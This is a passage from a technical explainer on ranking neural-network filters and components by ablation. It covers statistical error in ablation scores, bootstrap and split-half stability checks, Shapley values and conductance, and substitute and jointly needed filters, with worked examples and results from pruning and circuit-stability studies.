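One can repeat this for every k and cut the list where adding more filters makes little difference. The steps between values of k should be small. When Mishra pruned heads from the bottom of the ranking, accuracy stayed near normal and then fell sharply, reaching half its usual value after 40 of 336 heads in one model and 118 of 784 in another. In the smaller models, the first measurements missed the fall, so Mishra had to repeat them one head at a time.

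A single ranking of all the network's filters can fill up with filters from one layer. A fixed quota per layer prevents this, but ten places aren't enough to include every layer of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. Equal quotas also assume that layers matter equally. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes removing the same percentage of filters from each layer of VGG-19 in turn. Some layers mattered more than others for the task as a whole, and the pattern varied between classes. A single ranking is therefore better for finding the largest effects, though quotas are useful for seeing what each stage of the network does.

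### A cutoff from retrained networks

The remaining option is to keep only filters whose effects are larger than chance variation. In *Discovery of widespread transcription initiation at microsatellites*, Grapotte, Saraswat and colleagues (2021) did this with networks that read DNA where a short pattern, such as AC, repeats many times. Each network took 101 letters around the end of a repeat and predicted how much the cell starts copying DNA into RNA there. The researchers used a separate network for each type of repeat and examined the 50 first-layer filters in 14 of these networks.

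1. Remove one filter and measure the network's accuracy with the other 49. Accuracy here is the rank correlation between predicted and measured copying.
2. Train the same network ten times and calculate a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy.
3. Take half the width of that interval as the threshold (they expressed it as a logarithm).
4. Rank only the filters whose influence exceeds the threshold.

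If the accuracy interval ran from 0.78 to 0.82, for example, a filter would make the list only if removing it changed accuracy by more than 0.02. The list could therefore contain five filters for one network and none for another.

The threshold excludes effects no larger than those of retraining the network. This is a sensible way to judge whether an effect is big enough to matter, but it doesn't test whether the effect is real. Retraining changes every filter, whereas the removal experiment compares the same trained network before and after a filter is removed, using the same DNA. A drop of 0.005 could be perfectly repeatable in that network and still be excluded.

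The threshold may also depend on the number of retrainings. A confidence interval usually describes the uncertainty in an average, which shrinks as the number of networks grows. If Grapotte and colleagues calculated it this way, 40 retrainings would have roughly halved the threshold and let more filters pass. A threshold based on the spread of individual accuracies wouldn't shrink systematically with more retrainings.

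Retraining can't directly show whether filter 15 is stable, because filter 15 in the new network may detect something else. Checking stability therefore requires matching filters by what they detect. The paper on AI-TAC, a DNA network, does this by measuring how often a motif reappeared across training runs.

### How much of a score is chance

Even with a single trained network, the ranking depends on which images are in the test set. Suppose that, on 50,000 test images, removing filter P makes the network lose 120 correct answers and gain 80, a net loss of 40. Removing filter Q makes it lose 115 and gain 85, a net loss of 30, so P ranks above Q.

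For these images the ranking is exact, since the network gives the same answers every time. The uncertainty is about whether another 50,000 images of the same kind would give the same order. If removing a filter loses $L$ correct answers and gains $G$ on $n$ images, the standard error of the net loss (the typical size of its random error) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{L + G - \frac{(L-G)^2}{n}}$$

| Filter and test set | Lost | Gained | Net loss | Standard error |
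|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, 50,000 images | 120 | 80 | 40 | 14 |
| Q, 50,000 images | 115 | 85 | 30 | 14 |
| P, 5,000 images | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4.5 |

On 50,000 images, P's net loss is 2.8 standard errors above zero. If P were the only filter tested, we could conclude that its effect is probably real. On 5,000 images, the same effect would be smaller than its standard error, so we couldn't distinguish it from zero.

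The order of P and Q is undecided even with 50,000 images. Their net losses differ by 10, and if the two removals affect different images, the standard error of the difference is 20. If the true net losses were 40 and 30, Q would rank above P in about three samples out of ten. The error is smaller when both removals affect the same images, because only images on which the two altered networks disagree contribute to it. But the difference reaches two standard errors only if the networks disagree on about 25 images or fewer.

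Collecting more images helps slowly. If removing P and removing Q affect different images, separating the two filters by two standard errors would take 800,000 images, 16 times the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. Using the loss instead of accuracy may be more practical, since the loss also reflects small changes in the network's output.

Rounding inside the computer is another source of error. To measure it, Mishra disturbed a language model by about the size of a rounding error. The loss changed by 0.0001, which set the noise floor. The median effect of removing a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the floor, so most single neurons had effects too small to measure. The same check works for a convolutional network and takes little computation.

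### Why the top scores are too high

P's net loss of 40 is less impressive if P is the best of 512 filters. Even if removing each filter made no difference, on average, to the number of correct answers, some filters would still score well by luck on a sample of images. The table shows typical top scores in that case, assuming independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 14.

| Place in the ranking | Standard errors above zero | Net loss of correct answers |
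|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 | 43 |
| 2nd | 2.7 | 39 |
| 5th | 2.4 | 33 |
| 10th | 2.1 | 29 |

So 512 useless filters would produce a plausible top ten, and the scores of both P and Q would fit into it. Keeping the chance of any false entry below 5% requires a minimum score of about 3.7 standard errors, or 53 lost answers.

Chance also distorts the top filters' measured share of the total effect. Suppose that removing any one of 12 filters loses 100 correct answers, and removing any one of the other 500 has no effect. With a standard error of 14, those 500 filters have an average absolute score of 11, which adds up to about 5,600. The 12 filters then seem to account for only 18% of the total effect, although they are responsible for all of it.

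Filters with real effects are overestimated too, because the ones at the top are there partly through good luck. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with variance $\tau^2$, and the random errors have variance $\sigma^2$, then the best estimate of a filter's true effect is

$$\text{estimate} = \text{score} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When the two variances are equal, a filter that scores 60 has an expected true effect of 30. Real effects often include a few extreme values, and the formula overcorrects for those filters.

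The simplest remedy is to choose the top ten on one set of images and score them again on another. Useless filters then score about zero on average, and the scores of filters that do matter are no longer inflated. Bau and colleagues did something similar when they ranked filters on training images and measured the damage on other images. The scores from the second set are the ones to report, but using them to pick the best three of the ten would bring back some of the bias.

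### Measuring stability

The bootstrap shows how much a ranking varies without requiring new images. It resamples the existing ones as though they were the whole population.

1. Save the effect of removing each filter on each image. For 512 filters and 5,000 images, this is a table of 2.56 million numbers.
2. Draw 5,000 images at random from the 5,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
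3. Average each filter's effects over the drawn images and rank the filters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000. The network doesn't have to run again.
5. For each filter, sort its ranks and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is its rank interval.
6. Record how often each filter made the top ten.

A filter with a rank interval of 1 to 3 is securely in the top ten, while one with an interval of 6 to 40 could easily have missed it. If many filters have overlapping intervals, reporting groups such as "almost always in the top ten" and "sometimes in the top ten" is better than reporting an exact order.

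The bootstrap doesn't remove the effect of chance in the original sample. If 512 filters were all useless, the one with the highest score would still make the top ten in about half of the resamples, because every resample is drawn from the images on which it scored highest. On fresh images, it would make the top ten about 2% of the time. A filter's bootstrap frequency therefore can't replace a check on a second set of images.

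One can compare whole lists by counting the filters that two top tens share. Many papers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two top tens that share $m$ filters have an index of $m/(20-m)$, so nine shared filters give 0.82, eight give 0.67 and five give 0.33. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tentatively suggest an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a result stable. For a top ten, that means sharing about nine filters.

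Two lists of ten filters can overlap by chance. Lists drawn at random share 0.2 filters on average in a layer of 512 filters and 1.6 in a layer of 64. Sharing three filters is therefore fairly good evidence of agreement in the larger layer but weak evidence in the smaller one.

Split-half agreement uses all the filters, not only the top ten. One divides the images into two random halves, scores every filter on each half, and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Repeating this with different divisions and averaging the results makes it less dependent on a lucky split. Since each half contains only half the images, the correlation understates the reliability of scores from the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives an approximate correction:

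$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A split-half correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.67 after correction. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, multiplying a filter's score by this corrected value gives roughly its expected true effect, which is about 40 for a filter that scored 60.

Split-half agreement is also useful for comparing two scoring methods. Mishra tested whether heads that matter specifically for reasoning can be separated from heads that matter in general. The two rankings differed 0.97 to 1.08 times as much as reasoning-specific rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other, so the difference could have been noise. If ablation and conductance choose different filters, it helps to check first how well each method's rankings agree between halves of the data.

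### What studies of stability have found

Most recent studies of stability concern language models. Méloux and colleagues scored connections between components in GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, then selected the most important connections as a circuit. Across 100 bootstrap resamples, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56. Two top-ten lists with that index would share about seven filters. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts, but the reworded-prompt average covers only two of the three tasks. Circuits from the larger Llama models were less stable than those from GPT-2.

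They trace the instability to variation between individual prompts. When they measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2-small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a gradient approximation, it was often larger than the mean. An average over many prompts can still be precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But when many scores lie close to the cutoff, even that error is enough to move connections in or out of the circuit.

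Changing the method could alter the circuit even more. On a task about comparing years, one combination of settings gave a circuit with an index of only 0.09 against the study's reference circuit. Some circuits had as few as three connections, so replacing one connection could change the index a lot.

The choice of score can improve stability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and measured how much the circuits from each pair of sets overlapped. They tested conductance and a common alternative based on integrated gradients, which multiplies the total change in a component's activation by the average gradient along the path. The overlap was higher with conductance or about the same.

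The alternative can rank components in the wrong order because it gives each step along the path equal weight, even if the activation barely changes during that step. Suppose that the input $x$ rises from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches:

| Branch | Activation | Contribution to the output | True change | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $y = x^2$ | $\min(y, 0.25)$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
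| B | $y = x$ | $0.4y$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Branch A's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. But its activation rises by only 0.25 in that first half. Integrated gradients therefore ranks A above B, while conductance gives the correct order. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks the branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches.

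They also found that rewording could change which components a model used. When GPT-2-small matched verbs to subjects, the sentence patterns fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. Similarly, an image network could use different filters to recognise cars from the front and from the side. A list averaged over both views might be stable and still describe neither well, so the filters are worth ranking separately for any obvious subgroups of images.

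*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines whether the same components recur across inputs. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers listed the top 10% of components, then collected those that appeared on at least half of the lists. In the median case, this shared set made up 88.6% of an example's list when the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

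Two scoring methods agreed weakly even on the same example, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. The circuits they found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits one of them found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the list more than the choice of task did, and each method may be highly consistent while disagreeing with the other.

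A stable list can also fail the removal test. On a Boolean logic task, the same large components recurred across examples, but removing them did little more damage than removing a random set. Stability means the method would give a similar list again, which is necessary for drawing conclusions from the list but doesn't show that the filters on it matter.

### Single units and groups

If the effects of single units are too small to measure, larger groups may still give reliable scores. Mishra tested this on a language model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons, 8,960 in each layer. The table shows split-half agreement for groups of different sizes.

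| Neurons removed together | Split-half agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The ranking of single neurons was essentially random. Agreement became useful at about 100 neurons and stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. Pure noise should give a correlation near zero, so the negative value for groups of three suggests that the smaller figures are imprecise.

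For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra then compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each neuron separately. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, so the sum had the wrong sign 90% of the time. The sum was also typically about ten times as large as the group's actual effect.

Mishra attributes this to the effects of individual neurons cancelling out. Measurement error could also be responsible, because most of the individual effects were below the noise floor. Random errors would make only about half of the sums negative, but all 50 were, which suggests a systematic error or a real interaction between neurons. The neuron scores were also gradient estimates that had failed Mishra's check against true ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

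The threshold of 100 probably doesn't apply to convolutional filters, since it comes from one family of language models and one kind of task. A layer of VGG-16 has at most 512 filters, and each acts at every position in the image, which makes filters more like attention heads, whose individual effects Mishra found large enough to measure. The effect of removing Zhou and colleagues' bed filter was also far above any rounding error.

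In small networks, removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a non-convolutional network for handwritten digits with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of them reduced accuracy on 10,000 test images by between 1.4 percentage points (140 images) and 44.5 percentage points, depending on the unit. The language-model result is more likely to apply to wide layers in large convolutional networks, where each filter contributes little.

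Split-half agreement can show whether a particular layer has this problem. If agreement is poor even with all the available images, one can group filters that have similar weights or respond to the same images, and rank the groups instead. Describing what a whole group does takes longer than describing one filter, but the group's effect is one that the data can support.

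## Filters the ranking misses: substitutes and joint effects

A filter can contribute to the network's output and still score near zero if another filter compensates for its removal, as the whisker filters in the made-up cat detector showed. The ranking also makes the opposite error when it credits each of two filters with the full effect of something they only achieve together.

### Two filters, two ways to combine

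Suppose filters A and B have outputs $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 on some image, and removing a filter sets its output to zero.

Suppose filters A and B have outputs a = 1 and b = 1, and the later layers compute max(a, b), which is 1. Removing A leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and removing B also leaves 1, so both filters score 0. A and B are substitutes, so only removing both lowers the output, from 1 to 0.

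If the later layers compute min(a, b), the output is again 1, but now both filters are needed to produce it. Removing A, B or both lowers the output to 0, so each filter scores 1, although the output can fall by only 1 in total.

To distinguish the two cases, one can compare the drop from removing both filters with the sum of the separate drops:

$$E_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B$$

For the maximum, this excess is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For the minimum, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the output is the average (a + b)/2, each removal alone lowers the output by 0.5 and removing both lowers it by 1, so the excess is 0.

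Substitutes can also come in larger groups. Suppose ten filters each add 1 to the cat score, and the network answers "cat" if the score is at least 6. Removing up to four of them doesn't change the answer, so every filter and every pair scores 0 when influence is measured by accuracy. Each filter scores 1 when influence is measured by the cat score. This is another reason to measure the class score or the loss before concluding that a filter does nothing.

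Real networks contain such pairs. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes removing pairs of units from a small network for handwritten digits. For more than half of the images in one class, the network still gave the right answer after losing either unit 12 or unit 19 alone, but not after losing both.

Researchers don't always interpret the excess this way. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a model of gene activity in cells, removing two internal features together had 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone. For three features from the same biological pathway, the figure was 59%. The paper calls this redundancy. But substitutes produce a joint effect larger than the sum. A smaller joint effect is what min(a, b) produces, and it could also arise because a value already at its minimum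 can't fall further. The removals evidently damage the same thing, but this doesn't establish that one feature can replace another.

The paper also finds a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases, and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. This doesn't seem to follow, since removing the inputs of such a gate gives a joint effect smaller than the sum.

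### What Shapley values repair

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Applied to filters, it starts with all of them removed, puts them back one at a time, and records how much each one adds. The Shapley value is the average of these additions over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

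Here $N$ is the number of filters, $v(S)$ is the output when only the filters in $S$ are present, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of filters that come before filter $i$ in the order $\pi$. With two filters, there are only two possible orders.

| Order | A adds, max | B adds, max | A adds, min | B adds, min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

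Shapley values give substitutes a positive score instead of zero. They also keep the scores of jointly needed filters from adding up to 2 when the total effect is only 1. But each filter gets 0.5 in both cases, and also when the two are averaged, as in (a + b)/2. You therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of 0.5 whether removing the filter would cause a drop of 0, 0.5 or 1.

In the cat detector, the cat score is −3 with all four filters set to zero and 4 with all of them present, so their Shapley values sum to 7. Whisker filter A gets 2.2, its substitute B gets 1.8 (up from zero), the always-on filter C gets 3 and the unused ear filter D gets 0. C still ranks first because Shapley values, like single ablations, depend on the replacement value.

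The Shapley interaction index extends the method to pairs. With only two filters, it equals the excess above with the sign reversed, so it is −1 for the maximum and 1 for the minimum. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) points out that a negative index doesn't prove two filters are substitutes. If the output is a × (1 − b), filter B blocks filter A, and the index is also −1. The paper therefore scores substitutes separately, by whether each feature alone nearly suffices and the two together do about as well as the stronger one.

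Conductance sometimes makes the same correction with much less computation. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) studies a toy network whose output is a + b − ab. With a = b = 1 the output is 1, and removing either input changes nothing. Gradient × activation is also zero for each input, because the slope with respect to a is 1 − b. But as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, that slope falls steadily from 1 to 0, so each input's conductance is 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

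This doesn't work in general. If the outputs of the two whisker filters grow in proportion as a black image turns into a cat picture, A's output is larger throughout, so conductance gives A all 4 points and B none.

### Ranking filters by Shapley value

A layer of 25 filters has 2^25, or about 34 million, possible subsets. Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, treated this as the limit for exact calculation and sampled random subsets for larger layers. They used validation accuracy as the output and tested LeNet-5 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST).

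A second method, used for comparison, gives each filter in a layer a learned multiplier and trains the multipliers while the weights stay fixed. The table shows how many filters appear in both methods' top fives.

| Convolutional layer | Digits | Clothing | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 filters | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Second, 20 filters | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |

Adamczewski and Park call the agreement striking and infer that some filters are inherently more important than others. Among these layers, only the second layer on digits, where the two methods shared four filters, shows agreement far above chance. The best match was in a fully connected layer of 25 units, where both methods chose the same top five on clothing. Random choice would produce that match about once in 53,000 tries.

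Adamczewski and Park displayed the feature maps of the top filters. Some maps covered complementary parts of the image, and others overlapped. Filters with overlapping maps might be substitutes, but this can't be determined from their Shapley values alone.

*Neuron Shapley*, by Ghorbani and Zou, applied the method to all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, using mean replacement. They used half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to score the filters and the other half to test the result. Removing the top 10 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

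Reducing accuracy to the level of guessing required removing 30 filters ranked by Shapley value, or about twice as many ranked by conductance. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the conductance scores came from only 100 images. In a fairer test, where both methods used 25 images of carousels, removing each method's top 10 filters reduced accuracy on carousels to 20% with Shapley values and 64% with conductance.

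Three shortcuts made the calculation feasible:

- Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders instead of using all of them. In the max example, a filter adds either 0 or 1 in each order, so 100 random orders give its value to within about 0.05.
- They removed filters from the full network one by one and stopped when accuracy fell below a threshold, since a network that no longer works has almost nothing left to lose. This saved about a factor of ten.
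- They stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a test on a smaller network, this cut the number of samples by a factor of about 11.

Even so, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines. Conductance took 19 hours, but mainly because it was calculated for each filter separately. Calculating it for all the filters at once should take only about 5,000 forward and backward passes for 100 images with 50 steps each.

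*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) still estimates Shapley values for a network's units from random orderings of those units. Shortcuts that rule out filters early need more care. *MinShap* (2026) discusses the assumption that a component that adds nothing to some set of active components will also add nothing to a larger set. The minimum of A and B breaks this assumption, because A adds 0 on its own and 1 once B is present.

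Shapley values are also worse at finding substitutes in a large network than the two-filter example suggests. In Inception-v3, removing about 10% of the filters at random destroys accuracy, so most of the sampled orders stopped before 1,500 removals, or 8.7% of the filters. A substitute gets credit only if its partner has already been removed and the network still works. If every order stops at exactly 1,500 removals, this happens in 0.087²/2, or 0.4%, of orders. One of two jointly needed filters gets credit if it is removed before its partner and within the first 1,500 removals, which happens in 8.3% of orders. If the loss of accuracy is the same in both cases, the jointly needed filter scores about 22 times as high as the substitute.

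Working within a single layer reduces this gap. If a layer still works after losing half its filters, the corresponding figures are 12.5% and 37.5%, which differ by a factor of three.

Ghorbani and Zou's experiment with dropout, which spreads each function over more filters, fits this account. They trained two copies of a network to classify faces by gender, one with dropout and one without. In the dropout copy, the Shapley values were closer to zero, and removing the highest-ranked filters reduced performance less. Removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance, so some filters had no adequate substitute.

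### Task relevance and replaceability

Safaai and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of stand-ins in convolutional networks. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 (a small network designed for phones) five times each on CIFAR-100. They then used 5,000 training images to calculate several measures for every filter.

Task relevance is an estimate of the information that the filter carries about $T$, the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class:

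$$I(T;Y_i) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho_{T,i}^2)$$

Here $\rho_{T,i}$ is the correlation across images between $T$ and the filter's average output. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83.

Replaceability has two parts. Input capture measures how strongly the filter responds to variation in its input:

$$I_X(i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s_i}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the variance of the filter's output and $\sigma_0^2$ is the median variance in its layer. Peer overlap applies the same formula as task relevance to the filter's correlation with each other filter in the layer, and averages the results. A filter with high input capture and low peer overlap should be hard to replace.

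The rank correlation between input capture and task relevance within layers averaged 0.012 over the three trained networks. In separate runs that followed training from the start, it fell from 0.71 to 0.22 in ResNet-18 and from 0.72 to 0.02 in VGG-16. These runs give the better comparison because each pair of figures comes from the same networks. The correlation fell quickly, to 0.05 in VGG-16 after ten passes through the data.

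Peer overlap is closer to the everyday meaning of "replaceable", but the figure of 0.012 doesn't involve it. Safaai and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.05 between peer overlap and a measure that ranks filters almost exactly as task relevance does. This correlation supports their claim more directly.

The estimate of task relevance is itself unreliable. Recalculating it with a method that doesn't assume bell-shaped distributions produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.10 with the original. A noisy measure correlates weakly with everything, although the values of about 0.7 before training show that this one can detect an alignment.

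To show the practical effect, they selected the top half of a 256-filter layer in one ResNet-18, first by a single importance score and then by a score that combined input capture with task relevance. The two selections differed in 33 of 128 filters, about 26%. This result comes from one layer in one training run, and it concerns the top half of the list, not the top ten.

Their removal experiments are stronger evidence. They removed 2,720 filters one at a time, without retraining, and tried to rebuild each missing feature map from eight other filters in the same layer, using a linear formula fitted to the 5,000 images. If removing a filter raises the loss by 0.010 and inserting the rebuilt map leaves it 0.003 above normal, the rebuilt map has undone 70% of the damage.

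Among filters whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.001, the rebuilt map helped in 84.3% of cases, and the median recovery was 68.7%. Recovery correlated more strongly with how accurately the eight filters predicted the missing map (rank correlation 0.42) than with task relevance (0.23). Among filters with similar task relevance, recovery still correlated with prediction accuracy (0.22) but not with input capture.

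These filters differ from the substitutes in max(a, b), where the later layers automatically used B when A was missing. Here, removing the filter did damage even though the other filters were still present. Those filters carried much of the missing information, but the network had no connections that would use it correctly until the researchers supplied the formula.

Peer overlap is a poor guide to how replaceable a single filter is because it averages over the whole layer. In a layer of 512, a filter that has one near-copy (a correlation of 0.99) and is uncorrelated with the rest has a peer overlap of 0.004. A filter with a correlation of 0.2 with all the others has an overlap of 0.02, five times as high, but the first is probably easier to replace. When Safaai and colleagues compared filters with equal input capture, the one with the higher overlap did less damage when removed in 55.3%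 of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Input capture and overlap together explained less than 4% of the variation in damage.

Filters in deeper layers tended to need more peers to predict their feature maps. In the early layers, a single peer predicted the feature map nearly as well as all the peers together for 28% to 48% of filters. In the deepest layers, 67% to 78% of filters needed at least ten peers to come that close. Testing filters in pairs may therefore find many substitutes in early layers but miss most of them in deep ones.

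### What recovery after random pruning implies

Retraining can also let the remaining filters compensate for the removed ones. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, removed the same share of filters from every convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that classified 69% of ImageNet images correctly. They chose the filters either by a score or at random, worked from the last layer to the first, and retrained the network after each layer. The table gives the final accuracy after retraining on a tenth of the images and, in the last column, on all of them.

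| Filters removed by | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| Lowest sum of absolute weights | **66.7%** | **59.3%** | **43.6%** | **67.6%** |
| Lowest mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| Smallest gradient of the loss | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

Choosing filters at random did better than the gradient score and came within 0.6 points of the best method when retraining used all the images. In a 50-layer ResNet, it did slightly better than ranking them by the sum of their absolute weights. Mittal and colleagues conclude that networks recover because they are adaptable, not because the scores identify unimportant filters.

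*Convolutional Neural Network Pruning with Structural Redundancy Reduction* (2021) argues that the choice of layer matters more than the choice of filter. In its model, a layer works as long as its filters' total contribution stays above a threshold, like the ten filters that each add 1 to the cat score. Under this model, removing filters from a layer with many to spare, even at random, does less harm than removing the lowest-ranked filters across the whole network.

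In later results, random pruning competes well with other methods on some networks but not all. Safaai and colleagues compared pruning methods by the accuracy they preserved after brief retraining, averaged over a range of network sizes. On ResNet-18, random choice scored 0.61, gradient × activation 0.35, and the best method based on replaceability 0.67. Random choice beat the best replaceability method on VGG-16 (0.52 to 0.48) but lost to it on MobileNetV2 (0.29 to 0.42).

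Whether a network "needs" a filter therefore depends on the test.

| Test | What it shows if performance holds up |
|---|---|
| Remove the filter | The network as trained can manage without it while the others remain |
| Rebuild its feature map from other filters | The others carry much the same information |
| Remove the filter and retrain | The rest of the network can learn to manage without it |

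A filter can fail the removal test and pass the other two. Removing 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random destroys its accuracy, while VGG-16 can lose half of its filters and recover nearly all of its accuracy through retraining. The difference between the networks probably doesn't explain such a large contrast. Recovery shows only that a top-ten list describes how one trained network solves the task, which other networks could solve differently. The removed filters may still have contributed to the original network's accuracy.

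### Removing pairs and groups

The direct way to find substitutes is to remove filters together. The table shows how long this takes for a layer of 512 filters and 5,000 images, at the earlier speed of 1,000 images a second.

| Check | Altered runs per image | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every filter alone | 512 | 43 minutes |
| The other filters again, after removing one | 511 | 43 minutes |
| Every filter paired with each of its five most similar peers | up to 2,560 | 3.6 hours |
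| Every pair | 130,816 | 7.6 days |
| 100 groups of similar filters | 100 | 8 minutes |

Testing every pair is slow and produces many false positives. The excess combines three measured drops, so its random error is about 1.7 times that of a single drop if the errors are independent. The largest of 130,816 such values would reach about 4.5 standard errors by chance alone, so any promising pair needs to be tested again on new images.

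Removing a filter and rescoring the rest reveals its substitutes, because their scores rise. In the cat detector, removing B has no effect at first but lowers performance by 3.6 points once A is gone. Abbasi-Asl and Yu rescored filters in this way while pruning a layer of AlexNet with 256 filters. After they had removed 102 of them, at least one filter usually remained from each group of similar-looking filters. But if A and B are perfect substitutes, neither makes the top ten, so someone inspecting that list wouldn't think to remove one to check the other.

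Grouping the filters before ranking them closes that gap.

1. Record each filter's average output on every image.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of filters, and put highly correlated filters in the same group.
3. Remove each group as a whole and record the drop.
4. Remove random groups of the same sizes from the same layer for comparison.
5. Rank the groups by how far their drops exceed those of the random groups.
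6. In the highest-ranked groups, remove the members one at a time as well.

The last step is necessary because correlation alone can't distinguish substitutes from jointly needed filters. In both examples, $a$ and $b$ were equal. If the group's drop is large and its members' drops are near zero, the members are probably substitutes. If each member's drop is about as large as the group's, they are probably jointly needed. Mixed results are also possible, as in Mishra's language-model experiment, where most group effects had the opposite sign to the sum of the individual effects.

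Grouping by average output can also catch substitutes that detect different things. A whisker filter and an ear filter respond at different positions, so their feature maps hardly match point by point, but both respond to pictures of cats. The method still misses filters that replace each other only in large, loosely related sets, as many filters in deep layers seem to. The procedure is worth repeating on those layers with fewer, larger groups.

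A group of substitute filters can share one place in the top ten. The group's score is the drop from removing all of its filters together, and the images to inspect are those with the largest drop.

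## Filters that rank high without doing the computation

A filter can rank near the top even though it has little to do with how the network chooses its answer, just as a useful filter can rank low because other filters substitute for it. More images and more exact ablations don't correct this, because the score may already be an accurate measure of what happens when the filter is missing. The mistake is to conclude from a high score that the filter plays a large part in choosing the answer.

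### The argument from influence to role

Someone who inspects a top-ranked filter in order to understand the network usually relies on an argument like this:

1. Removing the filter changes the output more than removing any other filter does.
2. The size of the change is what the filter contributed while the network ran normally.
3. That contribution helped the network choose this answer over the alternatives.
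4. The filter therefore carries out part of the computation that we want to explain.

An ablation experiment establishes only the first statement. In the made-up cat detector, the other statements would also be true of whisker filter A if it had no stand-in. Filter A would then add 4 points to the cat score on cat pictures and nothing on other pictures, which is what recognising cats requires. But we know this because we know how the detector works, and we could not infer it from the size of the drop alone.

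Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call the premise of this argument causal relevance and its conclusion causal role. In their example from zebra finch research, suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing properly, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so the first result overstated what the region itself did. Ablating a filter is like the sudden silencing, since the later layers have no chance to adjust.

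Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating what operation it performs and working out what else should follow. If a filter detects whiskers, removing it should lower the cat score on pictures with visible whiskers but not affect scores on pictures of cars. Several kinds of filter have large effects but fail such predictions.

### Filters that cancel each other

Suppose a network's output is $a - b + c$. On an image where $a = b = 5$ and $c = 1$, the output is 1.

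| Filters removed | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
| $a$ | −4 | −5 |
| $b$ | 6 | +5 |
| $c$ | 0 | −1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 0 |

$a$ and $b$ tie for the largest effect, and $c$ has the smallest. Yet removing $a$ and $b$ together changes nothing, because they cancel and the output equals $c$. Removing $a$ alone does change the output by 5, but only because $b$ is no longer cancelled, so the change doesn't show that $a$ contributed to the answer.

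Gradient × activation, Shapley values and conductance from a baseline of zero don't help. They all give 5, −5 and 1, because the output is a plain sum. Replacing each filter's activation with its mean works if $a$ and $b$ are always 5, but not if they rise and fall together. If both follow the brightness of the image, spread evenly between 0 and 10, replacing either one with its mean changes the output by 2.5 on average. If $c$ is 0 on half the images and 1 on the rest, replacing it with its mean changes the output by only 0.5.

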